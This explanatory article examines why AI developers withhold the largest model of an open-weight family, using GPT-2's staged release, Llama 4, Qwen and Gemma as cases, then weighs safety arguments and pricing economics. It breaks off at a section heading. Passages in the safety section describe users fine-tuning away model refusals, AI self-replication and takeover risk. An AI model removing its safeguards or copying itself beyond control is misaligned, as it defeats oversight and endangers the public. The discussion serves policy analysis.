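# Withholding the Largest Model of an Open-Weight Family

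## What does it mean to hold back the largest model of an open family?

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two new language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. It also announced a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. The three made up a model family, which is a set of models in several sizes that one developer brings out under one name and generation. Behemoth was by far the largest. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that Behemoth was still in training and that its outputs had helped to train Maverick (a method known as distillation).

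Other developers divide their families in much the same way. For most of 2025 and 2026, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, gave away its smaller models and charged for access to the largest. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its Gemini models. Developers have a safety reason to withhold the largest model, since it may be the most dangerous to release, and a commercial reason, since customers will pay for it. How strong each reason is depends on what a developer gives away when it publishes a model, and on what "largest" measures.

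### Parameters, experts and training compute

Meta published the weights, or parameters, of Scout and Maverick. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers and run the model, whatever the licence says about use. To count as open source, a model must also come with its data recipe, according to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included this recipe. Without it, someone who downloads a model can run it and change it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

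A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and many current models have two such counts, total and active. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or a piece of one). In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Maverick alternates these layers with dense ones, and each token in a mixture-of-experts layer goes to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. So Maverick has 400 billion total parameters but uses only 17 billion, its active parameters, on a given token. Scout also has 17 billion active parameters, out of 109 billion. Behemoth had 288 billion out of nearly two trillion, which makes it about five times Maverick's size by the total count and seventeen times by the active count.

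A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, because the next token might go to any expert, so all of them have to be loaded. Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, takes up about 55.6 gigabytes. That is roughly two bytes per parameter. At that precision, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would need about 4.8 terabytes, far more memory than any desktop computer has.

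Active parameters set the amount of arithmetic per token, and through it the cost of running the model and of training it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into the training, and a rule of thumb gives it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. On the way forward through the network each active parameter enters one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. Take an invented model with 10 billion total parameters, of which 2 billion are active, and 500 billion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A dense model with 10 billion parameters would need five times as much for the same text.

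The rule ranks the Llama 4 models in a different order from their total size. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, so Scout, the smaller model, took nearly twice the compute, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Maverick's 2 × 10²⁴. Lockwood's page of notes on the family, *Llama 4*, gives more than 30 trillion tokens for Behemoth, so a full run would take at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times Scout's figure. These rough estimates leave out the later rounds of reinforcement learning and the computation that Behemoth performed as Maverick's teacher.

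### What a download allows

A customer of a closed model has API access, which means they send text to the provider's servers and get text back. The provider can log the requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user, or retire the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples), but the training runs on the provider's machines and under its rules.

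Someone who holds the weights can run the model with nobody watching and fine-tune it on anything, including to remove safeguards such as a learned refusal to help with weapons. In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on the governance of open-weight models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say such changes take minimal cost and effort. They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safeguards while fine-tuning for harmless purposes, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licence terms are a weak barrier to misuse. The researchers cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Meta says its newest open model, Muse Spark Open, went through extra safety training because others can modify and deploy it on their own (Mint, *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark*, 2026).

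Publication also can't be reversed, because people copy the files and pass them on. A company that finds a fault in a model behind an API can correct it for every user at once, but with published weights it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. This difference is a good part of why the decision about the largest model attracts so much argument.

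Open-weight models can also be offered through APIs, and several hosting companies sell API access to Muse Spark Open. But if one host turns a user away, the user can go to another or download the model.

### Five arrangements

A withheld model, then, is one whose weights the developer does not publish, whatever else the developer does with it. Some models stay withheld for good, some only for a time, and some come out incomplete or with conditions attached. In practice there are five arrangements:

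1. The developer never releases the largest model. Meta dropped Behemoth before any release, because of poor performance in Lockwood's account.
2. The developer sells it only through an API, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters that The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* covered at its launch.
3. The largest model carries another brand, as Gemini does beside Gemma, so that the open family looks complete without it.
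4. The weights come out after a delay. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and published weights for it on 15 October, as ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) recounts.
5. The weights come out with parts removed or under a restrictive licence. Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B handles only text, while Qwen3.8-Max, the version on Alibaba's own servers, also accepts images.

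Real releases combine these. The model card for the open Qwen3.8, from Alibaba's model team Qwen, lists further features that only the hosted version offers: built-in tools, a million-token context window by default, and the option to answer without writing out its reasoning first. The open version also has Qwen's own licence, which sets extra conditions for some large commercial services, whereas the 27-billion-parameter model came out under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open came out late and also carried conditions. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, its terms require a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to others through an API.

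These conditions have very different effects on safety and on business. A revenue clause protects Meta from cloud companies that would resell its work, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading the model and misusing it at home. Removing the vision component does limit what people can do with the model, at least until someone trains a replacement.

A promise to release weights later makes it harder to classify a model as held back, because outsiders cannot tell a delay from a permanent refusal until the files appear. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it sold access first and said the weights would follow within about a week, which they did. Mozilla's ranking of models sensibly has a separate label for weights that a developer has promised but not yet released.

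### Largest, newest, most capable

By December 2026, the newest, most capable and largest Qwen models were three different models. The newest was Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model whose weights Alibaba published on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Alibaba described Qwen4-Max as its most capable model and began selling it on 16 November, only through an API. The largest by active parameters was the open Qwen3.8, from August. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) gives both Qwen4-Max and its predecessor, Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion total parameters, but lists 71 billion active parameters for Qwen4-Max and 95 billion for Qwen3.8. Alibaba was therefore withholding the model it called its most capable, which had fewer active parameters than one anybody could download.

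Qwen4-Max is probably stronger than Qwen3.8-Max, but the size of its lead won't be known until someone other than Alibaba measures it. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Alibaba's launch charts list 75.7 for Qwen4-Max and 69.3 for Qwen3.8-Max. But the August model card listed 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max on the same version of the test. A change in the test settings may well explain the increase, which is about twice the lead that Alibaba claims for Qwen4-Max.

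Size and capability come apart because size is only one of the things that make a model good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power before it answers. More compute in the initial training still helps too. A newer model with better methods behind it can therefore overtake an older and larger one. Meta made this claim for Scout, which it called more powerful than every earlier Llama model, and those included a dense one with 405 billion parameters. (The claim was Meta's own, and Özcan and colleagues count Llama 4 among the releases that fell short of expectations.)

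Size is still some guide to capability. Özcan and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy and point out that, among the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some were around 400 times larger than others. With a gap that large, the larger model is very likely more capable. But when two models are a generation apart and have 71 and 95 billion active parameters, a buyer or regulator can learn almost nothing from the counts about which is more capable.

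Often the parameter counts of the open and closed models cannot be compared. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but for a closed model the public has only what the developer discloses and cannot check it. Alibaba disclosed both the total and active counts for Qwen4-Max. For Qwen3-Max, The Decoder reported "more than one trillion parameters" and 36 trillion training tokens, but not the active count, N, which the formula for training compute requires. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish no parameter counts for their current flagship models. The strongest Gemini is very likely larger than any Gemma, but nobody outside Google can say whether it is ten times larger or a hundred. In many cases, therefore, observers can only infer from price and performance that a developer is withholding its largest model.

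### The main developers in December 2026

Developers changed which models they opened several times in the second half of 2026. Alibaba had kept every Max model behind its API since the series began in January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It opened one in August, but sold the next, in November, only through its API. Meta announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, on 12 October and released an open one, Muse Spark Open, three days later. The French developer Mistral released Large 4 at the end of that month. Moonshot, a Chinese rival of Alibaba's, had meanwhile released Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters is larger than Qwen3.8-Max, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks*.

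| Developer | Largest open-weight model | Strongest closed model | Size of the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (2.4 trillion total, 95 billion active) | Qwen4-Max | Known from Alibaba: 2.4 trillion total, 71 billion active |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (816 billion total, 42 billion active) | Muse Wonder Full | Not known |
| Google | Gemma series (27 billion at the top of the 2025 generation, Gemma 3) | Gemini flagship | Not known |
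| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion total) | None confirmed | – |

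## What is the safety argument for holding back the largest size?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, because people might misuse it. Over the next nine months it published the model in four sizes, starting with the smallest. This was the first clear case of a developer holding back the largest model in a family on safety grounds, and most of today's arguments about the practice came up then.

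### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, large for the time (Alibaba's open Qwen3.8 has 1,600 times as many). *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company published a small version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

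OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. OpenAI did not plan to publish increasingly large versions until May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance. Under this staged release, it would publish one size, study how people used it, and then decide about the next.

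| Release (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.558 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May. It judged the model easier to misuse than the smallest version but much less dangerous than the full one, and it believed that many groups could already train something similar. It also shared the two larger versions privately with partners who studied the risks.

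The credibility scores come from one of those partners, a Cornell University team that asked people to rate news text written by GPT-2. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the team recruited participants online and had the models continue the opening of a New York Times story about North Korea. Doubling the model from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65 points, but doubling it again added only 0.19. OpenAI said this small last step made it more inclined to publish the full model. The evidence is thin, because the first stage had 125 people per version of the story and the team surveyed the three model sizes on different dates. In another Cornell test, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, but someone had hand-picked some of the samples.

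Researchers at a second partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI found no strong evidence of anyone misusing the published models, but added that it could not know of every threat.

Detecting the text turned out to be hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August it had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles but flags 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six of the articles it flags are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag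 about ten.

By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, then a student, trained his own version but held it back. In *Addendum*, an evaluation of that model, he explained that even an imperfect copy could save someone else much of the computing needed to build a better one.

Before OpenAI's final release, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had never worked on language models, and they estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. On most datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many other interested parties could too, and that defenders needed such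 models to recognise machine-written text.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (ADTmag, *OpenAI Language Model Update*, 2019). By then others had published larger language models, so withholding it no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI said it had stuck to the schedule to give the field a complete test case. It concluded that staged release and private sharing with partners were likely to be a foundation of responsible publication, and that the problems of large models would grow.

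OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 itself proved premature. Jack Clark, who worked there at the time, later wrote an essay about the decision in which he compared forecasting AI to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

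### The argument and its premises

Developers have since applied the same reasoning to much more capable models. The general argument is that the largest model in a family is the most capable, and some of its capabilities are dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights can never recall them or stop users from training the safeguards away, whereas one that offers the model only through an API can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Withholding the largest model therefore reduces risk, and people still get most of the benefit of open models from the smaller ones.

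The largest model in a family may not be the most capable, and among Alibaba's current Qwen models it probably isn't. Size is the most reliable guide to capability within one generation, where the models share their data and methods, as the GPT-2 models did. A developer that cares about safety should withhold the most capable model, whatever its size. Developers' published safety frameworks mostly work this way, since they tie safeguards to measured capabilities.

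Whether those capabilities are dangerous is also an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weak evidence that it exists, but developers may never get better evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a developer that waits for proof of safety will never publish, but continuing to publish until someone proves danger may mean finding the proof too late.

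The argument also depends on the largest model being substantially more dangerous than the second-largest. If the second-largest gives a terrorist nearly as much help, withholding only the largest achieves little. The Cornell scores suggest this problem on a small scale. By the time OpenAI was deciding whether to release the full GPT-2, people already found the half-size model's text almost as credible. How much danger rises with size is a separate, large empirical question.

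The premise about recall is the strongest of them, and it makes mistakenly releasing a model much harder to repair than mistakenly withholding one. The risk can also grow after release, because people find better ways to fine-tune an old model or connect it to new tools. But defences improve too, and an old model stops mattering once everyone has a better one, as happened with GPT-2.

There is good evidence that users can remove safeguards. Zhang notes that a malicious user can fine-tune away a model's refusals, switch off the filters around it, and train it to do harmful things it could not do before. The last is the hardest to guard against, because a developer that leaves dangerous material out of the training data cannot stop someone else from training the model on it.

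An API lets the provider monitor and withdraw a model, but how much safety this brings depends on how well the provider can detect misuse among a very large number of ordinary requests and keep the weights from leaking. The image generator Stable Diffusion was supposed to come out in stages, first through its developer's servers and later as weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began.

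The last premise, that smaller models keep most of the benefit, is partly empirical and partly a judgment about whose benefit counts. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise their colleagues to start with small open models, mainly because other scholars can then rerun the analysis on the same model and get the same result. Users also keep their data on their own machines. A trillion-parameter model may add very little for a sociologist who sorts thousands of survey answers, but it would matter more to a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI or a researcher who studies how the strongest models fail.

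### When would an open release do serious harm?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify this in a 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought other companies had such models or soon would, and he gave OpenAI's o3 perhaps a 35% chance of being one. He asked what would happen if someone published the weights of such a model.

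Greenblatt estimates that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such a model and the closed ones had good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. That accounts for only a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the full estimate must also include worse pandemics or assume a probability nearer to 0.3%. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people want to commit bioterrorism.

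He values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that releasing the weights would add that much economic benefit over offering the same models through an API, and on those grounds alone he would call the release harmful. Yet he concludes that it would probably do more good than harm, because open models might reduce the far greater dangers he expects later by letting outsiders do safety research and showing the public what AI can do. He gives a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will take over from humans, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people.

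When the later risk is this large, a tiny reduction in it outweighs the deaths from bioterrorism. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times the 100,000 bioterrorism deaths. So by Greenblatt's figures, a year of open access saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the later toll by one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks the later danger is a hundred times smaller would need a reduction of one part in 160, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt says he has not fully justified the benefit, and that open access would probably not be worth the deaths if he expected society to handle later risks reasonably well.

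He therefore advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases, though he would not campaign for them either. He would probably oppose open weights for models that can make AI algorithms improve about 50% faster, or that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He also expects the risks of release to outweigh the benefits once models can speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he is less sure of this.

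Greenblatt writes about capability and hardly mentions size, but one commenter under the post makes an argument that supports withholding only the largest model. According to this commenter, safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked instead with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. Models that small will become able to help with bioweapons somewhat later than the largest ones, so the world could get most of the research benefit in the meantime. A developer can also leave biology out of a small model's training data at little commercial cost, because customers who care about biology will pay for the large one anyway. According to a reply in the same thread, people do use models of 70 billion parameters, and these can come close to the frontier, which would shorten the period before the released models could help with bioweapons.

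### If others publish equally capable models

A developer adds little risk by publishing a model when people can already download one just as capable. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. The strongest objection to holding back is that this risk is low, which can be true even if every premise about danger is true. The objection applied to GPT-2 by November 2019, and it would apply to Alibaba's withheld Qwen4-Max if Moonshot's open Kimi K3 proved equally capable in the areas that matter.

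The objection does not apply to a developer whose model is ahead of every open one, because the marginal risk of releasing it is close to the full risk. The developer has far less reason to withhold the model if others will catch up in a few weeks than if they will take two years.

Marginal risk is also difficult to measure because, as Zhang points out, the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. In August 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. By Zhang's account, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. With the DeepSeek and Moonshot models as the baseline, gpt-oss appears to have added almost nothing, yet OpenAI's researchers concluded that it could add new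 biological capabilities.

A series of small releases can also add up. If each developer publishes a model slightly better than the last open one, each can truthfully say its own contribution was small, but together they take open models past any level that people would have accepted in one step. Leahy's reason for keeping his replica private also applies here, since a model may do little harm itself and still make the next one cheaper to build. But the series won't end if one developer stops, so this reply supports common rules more than restraint by one company.

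### Concentration of power

When the strongest models stay closed, a few companies decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Critics of OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2019, when VentureBeat reported that some found it ironic for a nonprofit with "open" in its name to start closing off its work. The concern has grown as models have become more capable. A company might keep the best model for itself, cut off a competitor, or give in to a government that wants to cut off a whole country. Zhang lists decentralising power as one benefit of open weights. Greenblatt thinks open models also lower the risk that a small group uses AI to stage a coup, because they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

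Publishing the largest weights would spread this power mainly to cloud companies, well-funded start-ups and governments, because a model with trillions of parameters needs terabytes of memory. That is still many more parties than one, including some that few people would choose. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post gives the example of North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one for weapons work.

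Greenblatt calls it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to release a model that may well help amateurs build bioweapons, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, has made the decision. A company that publishes such a model exposes everyone to the risk without asking them. Supporters of closed models can answer the worry about the company's power by accepting outside oversight of who gets access, but few companies would willingly give up that control. The worry is weaker when the company delays release by some months than when it refuses permanently, because its advantage ends when the delay does.

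### Access for safety researchers

Safety researchers want to fine-tune a model freely, study a version without refusals, and look at its internal activity, which an ordinary API does not let them do. If the most capable models show new kinds of failure, researchers who have only the smaller ones may miss those failures. Outsiders also cannot check a company's claims. VentureBeat made this complaint about GPT-2, and François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called OpenAI's handling of the model a publicity stunt.

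A developer that withholds its largest model can still give selected researchers private access, as OpenAI did with its four university partners in 2019. Greenblatt agrees that better access of this kind would make open weights much less valuable. But the company chooses the researchers and can turn down those it expects to be critical. The Brown students tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions. How much researchers lose in practice is uncertain. If the commenter who found little safety work on DeepSeek's largest models was right, most researchers were not using the biggest open models even when they could, perhaps because these are so expensive to run.

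### Using the delay

If other developers will catch up anyway, withholding a model only gives defenders time to prepare, which helps only if they use it. Defenders made some use of the GPT-2 delay. OpenAI's partners studied credibility, propaganda, bias and detection, and other developers, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, adopted staged releases. But OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text still fell well short of the accuracy the company thought necessary. OpenAI released the model anyway, because its fears had not come true and the last step up in size seemed to matter little.

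Withholding a model can even slow defenders down. OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models, which outsiders could not produce freely while the largest model was closed. The Brown students' dataset indirectly helped defenders. It contributed to RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), and OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa.

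Whether more openness helps defenders on balance depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. Zhang doubts that this is enough, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to protect every point of entry. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

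The most useful preparation against biological weapons is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening, with serious checks on who the customers are, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help experts design new pathogens. Such screening was not in place when he wrote in 2025. A developer that withholds its largest model for a year gives governments a year to require this screening, but cannot make them do so.

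## What does a company gain by selling its largest model and giving the smaller ones away?

Safety and profit can both be reasons for a company to keep its largest model behind an API, where it can charge for access. Its reason for giving the smaller models away is less obvious, because training them costs money and each free model gives some customers a reason not to pay for the large one.

### Versions of one product

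A trained model, like software, films and news, is expensive to make and cheap to copy. Economists call such products information goods. The cost of one more copy is a poor guide to the price, so sellers try to charge what each buyer is willing to pay, but they usually can't observe that. They can get around this by versioning, which means offering a better and a worse version at different prices and letting buyers sort themselves by which one they choose.

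Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, give an example with 100 customers for a piece of information. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 to have it immediately or $40 to have it late. The other sixty would pay $50 or $30. A seller with only the immediate version does best to charge everyone $50, and earns $5,000. If it adds a delayed version at $30 and raises the price of the immediate one to $100, the impatient customers will switch to the delayed version, because they gain $10 by buying it and nothing by paying $100. To keep them on the immediate version, the seller can charge at most $90, which leaves them the same $10 gain. It then earns 40 × $90 + 60 × $30 = $5,400.

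*Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) shows that a seller can often earn even more by making the cheap version worse. The seller earns a little less from buyers of that version but can charge more for the better one, because its buyers have less reason to switch. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railway companies that left the roofs off third-class carriages. A roof would have cost little, but the companies wanted to stop people who could afford second class from travelling third. Varian advises sellers to design for the top of the market first and then remove features for the cheaper versions. Alibaba did something like this with the open Qwen3.8, which lacks the hosted version's image input.

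AI companies also sell different versions of their models at different prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that prices within one company's range can differ 200-fold, roughly ten times the difference in cost.

### The cost of a free small model

In Shapiro and Varian's example, the cheap version still brings in $1,800. An open-weight model brings in nothing directly, so it is harder to justify. Suppose a hundred firms each value a company's large model at 100 and its small one at 40, and the company has no costs. If it sells only the large model, it can charge 100 and earn 10,000. Once it publishes the small model, every firm can get 40 of value for free, so a firm will buy the large model only if doing so leaves it at least 40 better off. The company can then charge at most 60 and earn 6,000, which is 4,000 less than before, even though every firm still buys the large model.

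If the small model were worth only 20 to each firm, the company could charge 80 and earn 8,000. In general, the highest price it can charge is the value of the large model minus the value of the best free one, so any increase in the free model's value lowers that price by the same amount. This gives the company a reason to keep its open models much weaker than its paid one.

| Value of the free model to each firm | Highest price of the large model | Revenue from 100 firms | Extra paying firms needed to make up the loss |
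|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | 100 | 10,000 | – |
| 20 | 80 | 8,000 | 25 |
| 40 | 60 | 6,000 | 67 |
| 70 | 30 | 3,000 | 234 |

The last column assumes that the newcomers value the models the same way the first hundred firms do. The number rises quickly because a better free model both increases the loss and reduces what each new customer pays. But a free model that is worth almost nothing won't attract any newcomers, so the company has to choose a quality in between.

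The revenue a company loses by publishing a small model also depends on what other developers have published. If a rival already gives away a model worth 40, the large model's price cannot exceed 60 whatever the company does, so publishing its own small model of the same quality costs it nothing more. Publishing one worth 50 would cost it another 1,000. A developer therefore loses revenue only by publishing a model better than the best open ones, and when rivals publish better models, it can do the same without losing revenue.

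### How adoption can repay the loss

Software companies have long given away one product to sell another. In the open-core model, a company publishes the central part of a program and charges for an edition with extra features. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, has a free edition and sells paid editions with functions that large organisations need. Customers get used to the free edition and pay when they outgrow it. AI developers can hope for the same, but their customers face more work when they upgrade. GitLab's paid editions contain the free program, whereas a larger model is a separate network that may respond differently to the same instructions, so customers have to retest their applications.

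Experience with one company's models can still keep customers from leaving. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect mathematically. In its setup, a developer sets a fee and decides how much information and tooling to publish, another company builds an application on the developer's model, and a rival later releases its own model. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, which increases its use, but it also makes it easier for the application company to switch to the rival. The application company learns how to get good results from the developer's model as it uses it, and loses some of that knowledge if it switches.

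The developer's best strategy depends on how much this learning matters:

- If it matters little, the developer will lose the customer anyway, so it opens everything and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make the rival harder to adopt.
- If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and becomes more open again, though not completely, so that the customer builds up enough experience to stay.

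How open a developer is may therefore depend on how hard it is for customers to leave. But the result fits closed models with good documentation better than downloadable weights, because Xu and colleagues assume that even a fully open developer can collect its fee. Someone who has downloaded the weights can stop paying unless a licence prevents it.

A developer can also earn money from a complement, a product people buy more of when another gets cheaper. Free models need computers to run on, and Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba charges companies to run its open Qwen models on its cloud service. They also cite Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which counted more than 150,000 published models that other people had derived from Qwen.

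How far this repays the loss depends on how many users choose the developer's own cloud. Suppose each firm that adopts the free model rents enough computing to earn its cloud provider a profit of 5, and one firm in five rents from the developer. The developer then earns an average of 1 per adopter and needs 4,000 adopters to recover the 4,000 it lost in the example. Meta had no such cloud business when it published its Llama models. It is not in the business of helping companies deploy models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*. A chip maker is in a better position than a cloud company because it sells to nearly all the clouds. This may help explain why Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face in September 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

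### Rival hosts and restrictive licences

If a company publishes the weights of its largest model, other firms can sell access to it without having paid to train it. In the example with a hundred firms and no costs, these hosts would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, and the developer would earn almost nothing from the model. Real hosts have to pay for computers, so the price would fall towards that cost.

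*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports prices that fit this account. It uses data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold OpenAI's closed GPT-5 there, while 16 hosts sold the open DeepSeek-V3. Weighted by use, the average price per million tokens was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Having more sellers does not lower the price if one company controls it. For example, five outlets offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

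Competition may not explain the whole price difference, since outsiders don't know what closed models cost to run, and open ones may cost less. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared models with similar scores on tests of ability and still found prices about 90% lower for the open ones. They counted 27 hosting companies at the start of 2025 and 90 near its end.

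Developers can respond with a licence that restricts hosting, as software companies did before them. In 2018 MongoDB, whose database cloud companies could offer as their own service, adopted a licence that requires anyone who does so to publish the code of the entire service. Meta's condition for larger businesses that want to resell Muse Spark Open has a similar purpose, and it also lets Meta ask for a share of the revenue.

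A hosting licence works best for models that customers can't easily run themselves. In the example of the hundred firms, suppose the small model is free and the company publishes the large one too, but lets nobody else host it for customers. If a firm would have to spend 70 to run the large model on its own machines, it would be left with 30 of value, less than the 40 it gets from the free small model. The company can therefore still charge 60 for access, even though it has published the weights. If running the model cost a firm only 30, the company could charge no more than 30.

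A company with an enforceable hosting licence may lose less by publishing its largest model than by publishing any of its smaller ones. Without such a licence, the largest may be the most damaging to publish, because it is the model customers pay for. Even with a licence, a host in another country may ignore the terms, and a customer with enough work to keep its own machines busy can still run the model itself.

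### The cost of running a very large model

Running a model with trillions of parameters is expensive mainly because someone has to pay for terabytes of fast memory even when nobody is using it. Suppose the machines for such a model rent for $50 an hour and can process 50 million tokens an hour. A host with enough customers to keep the machines busy pays $1 per million tokens, while a firm that needs only a million tokens an hour pays $50 for the same amount. Most firms will therefore rent access to a model this large even if they could download it, but they might run small models themselves.

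In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Mozilla also found that the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the best overall on a general index of ability, and the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below.

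Because of these costs, few customers would leave to run the largest model themselves if its weights were released, which weakens one commercial reason for withholding them. They can also give a developer a reason not to sell the model at all, since customers may not pay enough to cover the cost of serving a model that is only slightly better than a smaller one.

### Do free models take customers from paid ones?

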